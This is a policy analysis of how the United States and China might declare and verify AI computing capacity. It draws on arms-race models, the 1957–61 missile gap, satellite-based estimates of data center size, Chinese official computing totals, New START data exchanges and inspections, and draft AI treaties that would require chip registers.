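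The effect of a gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford and others in which a wide gap lowers the risk between mildly hostile rivals but raises it between bitter ones.

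### Doubt as protection and as a reason to attack

A weak state may hide its weakness to avoid an attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modeled a small power that can try to acquire advanced weapons and can refuse the inspections that would show whether it has them. It faces a big power whose intentions it does not know. The big power may be a dove, which never attacks; a hawk, which attacks even an armed opponent; or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small power is weak.

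Suppose the big power has a 20 percent chance of being a dove, a 60 percent chance of being an opportunist and a 20 percent chance of being a hawk. The small power loses 1 unit if it is attacked while unarmed and 0.5 if it is attacked while armed. A weapons program uses up 0.15 units and succeeds half the time. If inspectors reveal the outcome, the small power expects to lose 0.8 units without weapons and 0.1 with them. The program therefore reduces its expected loss by half of 0.7, or 0.35. This is more than 0.15, so the small power goes ahead.

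If nobody can see the outcome, the weapons do not deter anyone and help only after an attack has begun. The program is then worth 0.25 times the probability of an attack, so it is worth more than it costs only if that probability is above 60 percent. The small power may rely on its rival's doubts instead of building weapons.

Baliga and Sjöström show that when weapons are expensive enough, even the big power is better off with ambiguity, because its rival is less likely to arm. When weapons are cheap, some opportunists prefer inspections. Ambiguity can also hurt the small power, because an opportunist may attack it without realizing it is armed.

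Saddam Hussein tried this strategy before the 2003 war, and it failed. According to research that Baliga and Sjöström cite, he told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) explains how doubt can lead to war. If a state can see its rival's military investment as it happens, it can threaten to attack before the investment pays off, which deters the rival from investing. If the investment is hard to detect, the rival may try to finish it in secret. A state that expects this may attack without conclusive evidence. As a partial counterargument, *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that models predict too much war when they assume that states know in advance how power will shift.

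Baliga and Sjöström focus on whether a state already has weapons, and Debs and Monteiro on whether it is secretly building them. In computing, a leading state worried about a secret build-up would care more about how national totals change over time than about any single total. A state that is behind still has a reason to build faster if its visible weakness invites sanctions, even though hidden chips, unlike hidden missiles, do not deter an attack.

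### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could deploy as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years.

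Khrushchev knew he was behind. His first missile was expensive and took many hours to prepare for launch, so he deployed only a few while his engineers worked on a better one. He hoped his boasts would win concessions from the West, especially over Berlin. By 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

President Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. American U-2 spy planes had found no large deployments, but they had photographed only part of the country, and Eisenhower did not want to reveal the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Satellite photographs largely settled the question in 1961, and that September American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers.

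On 21 October, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric made the American advantage public in a speech to business leaders. He said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. He gave broad figures for American forces but did not list Soviet bases. Soviet leaders already knew they were behind, but they now learned that the American government also knew and was willing to say so publicly.

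Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile race as a case in which secrecy made a wide gap dangerous. They argue that Americans built missiles rapidly because they wrongly believed they were behind, and that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. The dates only partly support this. Eisenhower had given long-range missiles top priority in 1955, before Khrushchev's boasts, and Kennedy's government kept expanding the force after it knew the United States was not behind. By the mid-1960s the United States had about a thousand intercontinental missiles. Also, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model is about safety precautions, which the number of missiles does not measure.

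Historians disagree about why the American build-up continued. Desmond Ball emphasized bargaining among the White House, the armed forces and Congress. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, blamed uncertainty about what the Soviet Union would build. In 1967 he said that it had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, so he had prepared for the worst plausible case. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. McNamara had reason to present his decisions as prudent, but if he was right, an accurate count of existing missiles was not enough to stop the race.

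The effect on the Soviet Union is also disputed. In May 1962, Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba. The political scientists Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush argued that he was trying to make up for the inferiority the Americans had exposed. In his memoirs, Khrushchev said his main aim was to protect Cuba from invasion, but he added that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had built as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. It had begun developing some of them before the Cuban crisis, so neither the crisis nor Gilpatric's speech can fully explain the build-up.

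Baliga and Sjöström's argument fits these events fairly well. Khrushchev relied on doubt about the size of his arsenal while he had few missiles, and the Soviet Union built many more after the Americans had seen through his bluff. But he would probably have waited for a better missile anyway.

His fear that known weakness would invite an attack also had some basis. In September 1961, with Berlin in crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a limited first strike on Soviet nuclear forces, which looked feasible partly because there were so few targets. Kennedy never ordered the strike. The United States had not attacked during the years of doubt either, so the danger that Debs and Monteiro describe did not materialize.

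### Wide and narrow gaps in computing

If the capability gap between the United States and China is as wide as the gap in computing capacity, the models of careless racing suggest publishing it would probably reduce the risk of an accident, because the leader would know it had time to be careful. The leader may still keep building, as the United States did after 1961.

A visibly wide gap could also provoke the follower to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that expected its rival to build superintelligence first would hold back from attacking only if it thought it could still win the race. On their assumptions, a race that close would leave the leader no time to spare for safety, which would risk an accident. They also doubt that a state could hide such a project. If they are right, withholding a declaration would not avoid either danger.

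The computing gap may also mislead officials, since the hypothetical leader's eightfold lead in capacity can shrink to a twofold lead in training. Officials who saw only the two totals might think the leader was safely ahead. The follower, knowing how good its own algorithms were, might see a chance to catch up by cutting back on safety.

Publishing a narrow gap is riskier, especially if both governments think the race is nearly over. Returning to secrecy at that point might not help, because if they had exchanged totals every year and stopped as the figures converged, each could guess why. The agreement would have to set out from the start how much they would disclose once the gap had narrowed.

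Whether the lagging side gains when its lag is revealed depends mostly on what the leader believed before. If the leader had been reacting to an inflated estimate, an accurate figure could ease the pressure on the lagging side. If the leader had made concessions out of caution, the lagging side would lose them, as Khrushchev lost the benefit of his bluff. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China already knows it is behind in AI models and hardware and wants agreements in order to slow everyone else down. If so, Beijing would learn little about its own position from an exchange of totals, which would mainly affect how Washington and other capitals treated China.

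Rival governments may react differently to the same figure. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, modeled a country with one adversary that would attack it if it were weak and another that would attack preemptively if it were becoming strong. Whether it makes sense for such a country to be ambiguous about its military capacity depends on how aggressive the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

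A follower might also be able to use its position to bargain with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap, so the leader would need a fairly good idea of the gap's size before making the offer.

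## What outsiders can already see

Each government already has a rough idea of the gap, because satellites can photograph large data centers and chip companies report their sales to investors. The better these outside estimates are, the less a declaration would add. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database covered 99 AI data centers in late November 2026.

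### How analysts find and size a data center

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search for data centers usually starts with news reports, company announcements or social media posts, which may name only a city or county. Analysts then look through satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

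From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse except for its equipment. Cooling units cover the roof or the ground beside the building, diesel generators stand in rows for backup power, and a substation connects the site to the grid. American companies normally need an air quality permit for the generators, and local governments often publish the applications. These list the number and power of the generators, and sometimes include blueprints and the owner's name.

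To estimate a site's size, analysts count the cooling units and their fans and compare them with manufacturers' specifications:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity that servers and network equipment use, and the overhead allows for heat from everything else. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit works out to almost exactly the same figure.

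The number of chips follows from the power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network).

Epoch AI often multiplies the power drawn by AI chips by 1.74 to account for the other IT equipment. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so with this overhead, 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 82,000 of them.

Epoch AI's cooling model produced estimates between 77 and 118 percent of other figures, where those were available for comparison. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. It expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentified equipment causes larger errors. The model's first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans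 outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months earlier, and it often cannot tell which company rents the chips.

### How much they have found

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use these data to ask how small a site would have to be for outsiders to miss it. They report that Epoch AI had located facilities with 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had also traced 15.7 million chips to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China.

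The units are H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. The 15 percent figure is older than the 20.2 million total. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which in November 2025 counted 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Those sites' capacity is only 12 percent of 20.2 million.

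Epoch AI has since found much more. Its *AI data centers* covered 44 percent of world capacity in September 2026, at 86 sites. The estimate for 6 November was 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 78 percent. The range is wide partly because nobody knows the world total exactly.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership, analysts don't follow the chips themselves but divide each manufacturer's estimated sales among the buyers, using company accounts, capital spending and other analysts' estimates. They can say that Google owns about a quarter of the world's capacity without knowing where all of it is.

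The Chinese figure agrees with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That share excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, includes both and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 460,000 of these came from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. Chinese companies rented the remaining million or so abroad.

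The smuggling estimate is sensitive to new reports. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news broke of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on the computing that Chinese models need, also reached about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk says it is confident only to within an order of magnitude.

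The main public evidence on small sites is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts. They rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose image-recognition program identified every site above that size in his sample and missed four that drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The true limit could therefore be well below 10 megawatts. Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one.

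Outsiders will probably struggle to identify data centers below some size, because smaller sites need less conspicuous cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. At 1 megawatt, a data center can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 megawatts it fits in a 12-meter container. Deliberate concealment would make a site of any size harder to find.

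The limit is in megawatts, so more computing fits below it as chips become more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest AI data center, imply nearly 12,000 for the same power. Its figures for Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia imply about 4,800, so the same computing capacity needs more power there and is easier to spot.

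### China's official totals

China already publishes a national total of a kind. Its ministries report "intelligent computing" capacity, which they count separately from general-purpose computing and supercomputing, in EFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second). The industry ministry's total was 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, according to People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*. A year later it was 2,185, according to Lin and Zhang's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). A Russian news report, Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*, gives 2,592 for the end of September 2026.

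Converting these totals into H100s requires knowing the number format, because a chip works faster when it uses fewer digits. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 67 trillion with ordinary 32-bit numbers. The September total would equal 2.6 million H100s if it were in 16-bit format, 1.3 million in 8-bit or 39 million in 32-bit. The last figure is about twice the world's estimated stock at the end of 2025, so the total cannot be in 32-bit format.

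News reports of the totals generally leave out the number format. *Computing power is productivity* (Shen, 2026), a business article, says the March 2026 total of 1,882 EFLOPS is for 16-bit numbers. But an earlier national target, 300 EFLOPS for 2025, used 32-bit numbers, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Comparing that target with the newer totals would greatly overstate the growth.

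Even with the format settled, the two units would not match exactly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed but uses 16-bit speed for chips that have no 8-bit mode, so those chips count for half as much as they would if all chips were compared at 16-bit speed.

The totals also measure installed hardware, much of which may be idle. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a report by a Chinese government think tank, found that use varied widely between AI computing sites and singled out those built by local governments and state-backed companies. It is also unclear whether the agencies count capacity the same way. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* cites a planning commission figure of more than 2,450 EFLOPS for the end of July, at least 12 percent above the industry ministry's figure for a month earlier.

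The official totals are plausible. China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). In 16-bit format, that equals the capacity of 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk estimates 1.8 million, excluding capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.12 million is lower mainly because it omits smuggled chips and chips from Chinese manufacturers other than Huawei. The official figure and ChinaTalk's estimate are uncertain enough that their closeness could be a coincidence.

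| Estimate | Date | Million H100-equivalents | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, world | End of 2025 | 20 | Leading AI chips sold in recent years |
| Epoch AI, five largest US owners | End of 2025 | 14 | Chips they own in any country |
| Epoch AI, China | End of 2025 | 1.1 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to Chinese companies, without smuggling |
| ChinaTalk, China | 2026 | 2.8 | All chips in China, plus capacity rented abroad |
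| Chinese official total | September 2026 | 2.6, if 16-bit | AI computing capacity in China |

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of world AI computing capacity. Their lead over China is about thirteen to one using Epoch AI's figure for China and five to one using ChinaTalk's. The five-to-one ratio probably counts some chips twice, since Chinese companies may rent from the same American owners. Neither government needs an exchange of totals to know who is ahead, but an exchange could replace this wide range with a single ratio.

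### What Washington collects

The US government does not appear to publish a comparable total, and it came close to collecting a site list only once. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require companies to report the location and total computing power of every cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit format. The department proposed a rule for regular reports in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

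Companies have also resisted such reporting. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. The miners sued, and within weeks the office dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had collected. Information about foreign customers is scarce too. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say. A rule proposed in January 2024 would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but it had not taken effect when ChinaTalk published its estimate.

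The Chinese government has more of the records needed for a declaration than the US government does. According to Global Times, a state platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities, though these include ordinary data centers. A 2026 notice from the Shanghai Municipal Data Bureau and Shanghai Communications Administration requires companies that supply computing through the city's platform to report the type and scale of that computing. China could therefore probably compile a declaration from government records, while the United States would need a new law, a new rule or the companies' cooperation.

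### Whose sites are easier to see

Outsiders can learn more about AI computing sites in the United States than about those elsewhere. American permits are often online, listed companies describe their spending to investors, and executives advertise their largest projects. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, partly because the largest sites tend to be there. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites in other countries to balance its coverage.

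Chinese officials can see on a public website that the five largest sites in the database are all American. Together these sites hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice China's official total for September on the 16-bit reading.

Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of Chinese sites, though it takes more effort. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows one campus from the first land clearing in October 2023. Analysts judged that its first building was running in June 2025 because they saw colored blurs on the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning. Parked cars helped them confirm the date for another building, and for a third they relied on a local government notice that construction was complete. They estimated the campus's capacity at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026.

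Chinese authorities and companies reveal other sites themselves. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's list of firms due for energy inspections, *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单* (2026), names individual data centers, including a Tencent AI computing center. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the company Envision announced in August that a campus in Ulanqab, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, had begun operating. But such disclosures are scattered and rarely give enough detail to calculate capacity.

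If the two countries exchanged site lists, China would therefore probably give up more secrecy per site than the United States. A list would confirm an address and correct an estimate for most large American sites, but it would provide the first reliable figure for many Chinese sites. The United States would still disclose information about more computing in total, and American intelligence may already know much of what China's list would contain.

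### What hiding large sites still protects

If a nonprofit with commercial satellite images can account for nearly half of world capacity, an intelligence agency with its own satellites, intercepted communications and informants can probably account for most large sites. A government would therefore hide little from its main rival by keeping those sites off a list, which is an argument for site lists. Commercial competitors can buy similar information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a data center model that also relies on satellite images.

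The argument is strongest for the location and approximate power of the largest campuses. It barely applies to smaller sites, where much of the capacity may be. Epoch AI warns that data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount, and its database omits roughly half of world capacity. China's own figures, as reported by Interfax, show 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each in September, or at least about 520,000 chips in total. Even if all of those 520,000 were Huawei's 910C, which ChinaTalk counts as about 0.77 of an H100, they would make up only 15 percent of the official total. A site list would show whether the rest is at the same 52 sites or spread over hundreds of smaller ones.

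Outsiders can also see a building much more easily than the chips inside it. Epoch AI assumes Huawei chips when it puts Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. With hardware as efficient as that at Colossus 2, the same 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei is unlikely to fill its own campus with Nvidia chips, but another Chinese company might. A site list with only addresses and power would not resolve this uncertainty. Adding chip types would give the rival information it probably did not have.

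An estimate is also less useful than an official figure. An agency that publishes its evidence may reveal how it got it, which is why Eisenhower did not want to disclose the U-2 flights. A rival can quote a declared figure openly, and the state that declared it can hardly dispute it. Exact figures for declared sites would also improve estimates of undeclared ones. Epoch AI has already adjusted its cooling model to the few sites for which it had reliable figures. With a hundred such sites, a rival's analysts could estimate the rest much more accurately.

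## Full site lists and the inspections they allow

A rival can already find most of the largest sites, so the best argument for a site list is that inspectors can visit a single address and compare what is there with what the government declared. They can't check a national total by visiting one building, because the total combines the capacity of many.

A site list also makes any unlisted AI data center a violation. Suppose a satellite photographs an unfamiliar data center in the follower's territory. If the follower has declared only a total of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, its officials can reply that the total already includes the building. If it has declared a list of 50 sites and this is not one of them, the leader only has to show that the building contains AI chips to prove a violation.

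Site figures also help explain disagreements. Suppose the leader's analysts put the follower's capacity at 1.8 million, 20 percent above the declared total. They may have assumed the wrong type of chip, or the follower may be lying. If their estimate is about 20 percent above the declared figure at every site, a wrong assumption is more likely. If 48 sites match and two seem to hold far more than declared, inspectors can visit those two.

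### One inspection, step by step

The follower declares that its Site 17 holds 30,000 H100s and provides the address, a plan of the buildings and the chips' serial numbers. Inspectors name Site 17 only after their plane lands, so the operator has little time to prepare. No chips may then enter or leave the site until the inspectors have finished.

H100s usually come in servers of eight, so for 30,000 chips the inspectors should find 3,750 servers, or about 940 racks if each rack holds four. They can count the racks in a few hours and open some of them to read serial numbers. A server full of dummy boards would look normal from outside, so they might also run a test calculation to check that the cluster is as fast as 30,000 H100s should be. This would interrupt the operator's work. The electricity meter is a rough check, because 30,000 busy H100s should draw about 42 megawatts, including servers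 and cooling. The inspectors then search the rest of the site for chips the follower did not declare.

Six months later the inspectors return. Suppose the follower has meanwhile moved 10,000 of the chips to a secret site and replaced them with 10,000 from Site 30, which is also on the list. The count at Site 17 would still be correct, but a third of the serial numbers would belong to chips that should be at Site 30.

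| Step | Location of the site | Figure for the site |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site | Not needed if sites have numbers | Useful for favoring large sites |
| Traveling there and closing the exits | Needed | Not needed |
| Counting the chips | Not needed after arrival | Needed |
| Searching for undeclared chips | Needed, with a plan of the buildings | Needed |
| Checking whether chips have moved | Needed for both sites | Needed, with serial numbers |
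| Adding up the national total | Not needed | Needed for every site |

The follower has to commit to a figure for each site before the inspectors choose which one to visit. If it could wait until they named Site 17, it would tell the truth about Site 17 and could still lie about the other 49. Inspections under a national total are also weak, because inspectors who count 30,000 chips in a building have no figure to compare with their count. The rules for disclosing locations can be looser, because inspectors need only the address of the site they are about to visit.

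### What the United States and Russia told each other

New START, the most recent treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, relied on a list of this kind. It took effect on 5 February 2011. Each country could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The US government explained the rules to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

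Within 45 days of signing the treaty, the two governments had to exchange plans of every site open to inspection, and within 45 days after it took effect, figures for missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads at each base. They then updated the whole database every six months. Between updates, they reported most changes within five days, but not changes in warhead numbers. A government also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left its factory, so that the other side could watch it leave by satellite.

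Much of this came from START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced. The US State Department's *Notification Protocol* for START I contains the same five-day rule. Under START I, inspectors could read identifiers on missiles built for mobile launchers, according to the US State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*. New START required an identifier on every missile and heavy bomber. AI chips resemble mobile missiles in that a truck can move them elsewhere overnight.

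New START's negotiators also faced awkward cases that would recur in computing. They limited launchers that were not deployed, because a country could otherwise stockpile them and deploy them suddenly. A computing agreement would need a similar rule for chips in warehouses. The negotiators listed submarines under repair as being at their home bases, to keep inspectors out of shipyards, where neither navy could protect its secrets. They also exempted test bombers from inspection but allowed each country only ten. If governments insisted on exempting some military data centers, they could likewise cap their capacity.

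Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Ten could take place at missile, submarine and bomber bases. The other eight were for inspecting weapons that were not deployed, confirming that the other side had converted or destroyed weapons, and visiting sites that had once been on the list. If computing inspectors had the same quota and never visited a site twice, they would reach 36 percent of the follower's 50 sites in a year but 15 percent of the leader's 120.

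At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose a missile and counted the objects on its front end, and the hosts could cover these objects to hide their design. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check with a radiation detector. This let them confirm the number of warheads without learning how the warheads worked. Chip inspectors could similarly count servers without seeing the models or customer data on them, but they would still learn which chips the operator had bought and how it had connected them.

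### What the public learned

Under New START, each government received far more information than the public did. Each could publish its own data but generally needed the other's consent to publish what it had received. Either could release the national totals for the three categories the treaty limited. Exact coordinates, identifiers and site plans had to stay secret unless both governments agreed to release them.

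START I had been more open. Hans Kristensen, in *New START Data Exchange*, describes a memorandum with detailed figures for each weapon and facility, which the two governments exchanged twice a year. He was told that Russia objected to publishing it, but the United States gave copies to people who asked, so a member of the public could learn how many missiles a base had. The public did not get precise locations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the governments exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under a separate, classified agreement.

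The first public figures under New START, released in June 2011, gave only three numbers for each country. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Kristensen used them to check his own estimates. He had estimated that Russia had 534 deployed missiles and bombers, and the official total was 521. But Russia's last total under START I, for July 2009, had been 630, and he could not tell which missiles accounted for the reduction. The State Department later published more detail on the weapon types it was counting, Defense Daily reported.

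Kristensen warned that other nuclear powers would be harder to bring into arms control if they could see less of what the two largest were doing. The same could happen in computing if the United States and China did not share their site lists with other countries. A third country asked to declare its own sites would then have to take the American and Chinese lists on trust.

The two START treaties show that governments can decide separately how much detail to declare and who sees it. The United States and China could exchange full site lists in confidence and publish only the totals, although this would not ease either government's fears about its rival.

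### How the exchange ended

Both governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic but kept exchanging data for a time. In August 2022, Russia refused to let inspectors return, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. In January 2023, the State Department told Congress it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022.

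President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States responded by withholding its own, although it still published its national totals that May. Both governments said they would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

For almost three years, the United States received figures for Russian bases but could not check them on the ground. Satellites could still count silos but not the warheads inside the missiles. A computing agreement would have the same problem if inspections stopped, because satellites cannot see the chips inside a building.

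China could have the same complaint as Russia. Inspectors need visas, flights and a way to pay their expenses, and sanctions can disrupt all three. If the United States sanctioned the Chinese agency that employed the inspectors, it could unintentionally end the inspections.

### A draft treaty for AI chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains detailed rules for an AI site list. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their draft would halt large training runs, so it requires much more detail than a cap on national capacity would.

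The rules apply to any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, if the chips share a location, are connected by a fast link or work on the same task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The memory limit matters most for chips like Nvidia's H20, which has 96 gigabytes of memory. Fourteen H20s would exceed the memory limit, but it would take more than 100 to exceed the limit on computing power.

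Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 by calculating how long a small cluster would need for a forbidden training run. Their draft bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². Sixteen H100s working at half their rated speed with 8-bit numbers would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the higher one in two years.

Within 120 days after the treaty takes effect, each government would have to submit a register of its clusters that lists the chips' location, type, number and connections, and their serial numbers where available. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days, twice as often as New START required. It would also have to announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days in advance and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

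Governments would also have to bring all these clusters into declared facilities. A large data center could stay where it is, under its current owner, but smaller clusters might have to move into larger buildings, with their owners using them remotely. This would leave fewer sites to list and inspect. It would also make the agreement much more intrusive than New START, which did not require either country to concentrate its weapons at fewer bases.

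Counting chips would not be enough to enforce a ban on training, so inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later reduce the need for inspections, but they think these are probably years away.

### Who would see the register

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the register would go to a technical body overseen by a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run between the two thresholds, and the body would share information about declared runs with both governments. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from a training site. Since both governments would also help monitor the chips, each would learn where many of the other's sites were.

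Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under this version, the register would go to an international agency whose 15-member council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The agency would have to protect commercial and state secrets. It would tell member states about a declared training run only if it concluded that the run broke the treaty.

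The two versions require almost the same register but differ in who learns what. The international agency would keep more from the rival, as long as its staff did not leak. The two-country arrangement relies less on that agency's honesty, because each government can check the evidence itself. China might well prefer this, given what happened to the UN inspections in Iraq.

The book's version also provides for inspections of suspected sites that are not on the register. If a majority of the council agreed, the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Any country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. Emptying a large site in a day would be difficult, since ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers that together weigh roughly 160 tonnes. The cooling equipment would still be there even if the servers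 were gone. A few racks would be much easier to remove. The accused country could also refuse the inspection. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists data center inspections among the methods that require the suspected state's permission.

### Missing sites and lasting knowledge

No one can tell from a site list alone whether it is complete. Scher and colleagues expect that outsiders could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. They therefore rely on governments to find small clusters in their own countries through sales records, interviews and police work. They acknowledge this may fail if a government deliberately undermines its own search, so they add whistleblowers, intelligence and inspections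 of suspected sites.

A missing site matters most under a halt like the one in the draft treaty. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed 10²⁴ operations in about three days, using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of its rated speed. A site with 1,000 would need about a month. The draft therefore depends on finding sites of this size, and its authors are not sure anyone can.

A government also cannot take back a location it has disclosed. If the agreement collapsed, the rival would still have the list and might use it to choose targets. The capacity figures would soon become outdated. If the leader's capacity grew by 50 percent a year, it would have 27 million H100-equivalents after two years, more than half of them added since the list was made. But companies often expand on land they already own, where they have power lines and permits, so the addresses would stay useful for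 much longer.

New START left each country with forces that the other could not locate from the treaty's database. Russia had to list its mobile launchers by base, but they could leave their bases and hide in the countryside. The US government considered this stabilizing because the launchers could survive an attack. Data centers cannot move, so a full site list would permanently reveal the location of everything on it.

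Moving chips into fewer facilities would increase this exposure. Scher and colleagues see consolidation as an advantage because it makes chips easier to disable if a country breaks the treaty, and the notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* refer to destroying them. The book's version of the treaty allows military action against AI hardware as a last resort. A government might accept this if it trusted the process for judging violations, but it would also have to trust its rival not to act on the same information outside that process.

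Governments could reduce the risk by declaring sites in stages. Scher and colleagues suggest declaring sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, then those with more than 10,000 over the next 30 days. The rival would already know about most sites in the first group, so a government would have given away little if the agreement failed early. However, they point out that a government planning to cheat would have more time to hide its smaller clusters.

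## National totals and how they could be checked

If the two states declared national totals instead of site lists, neither would reveal where its sites are. The leader would declare 12 million H100-equivalents and the follower 1.5 million, so anyone could calculate that the leader has exactly eight times as much capacity. Outside estimates of the real gap between the United States and China are much less precise.

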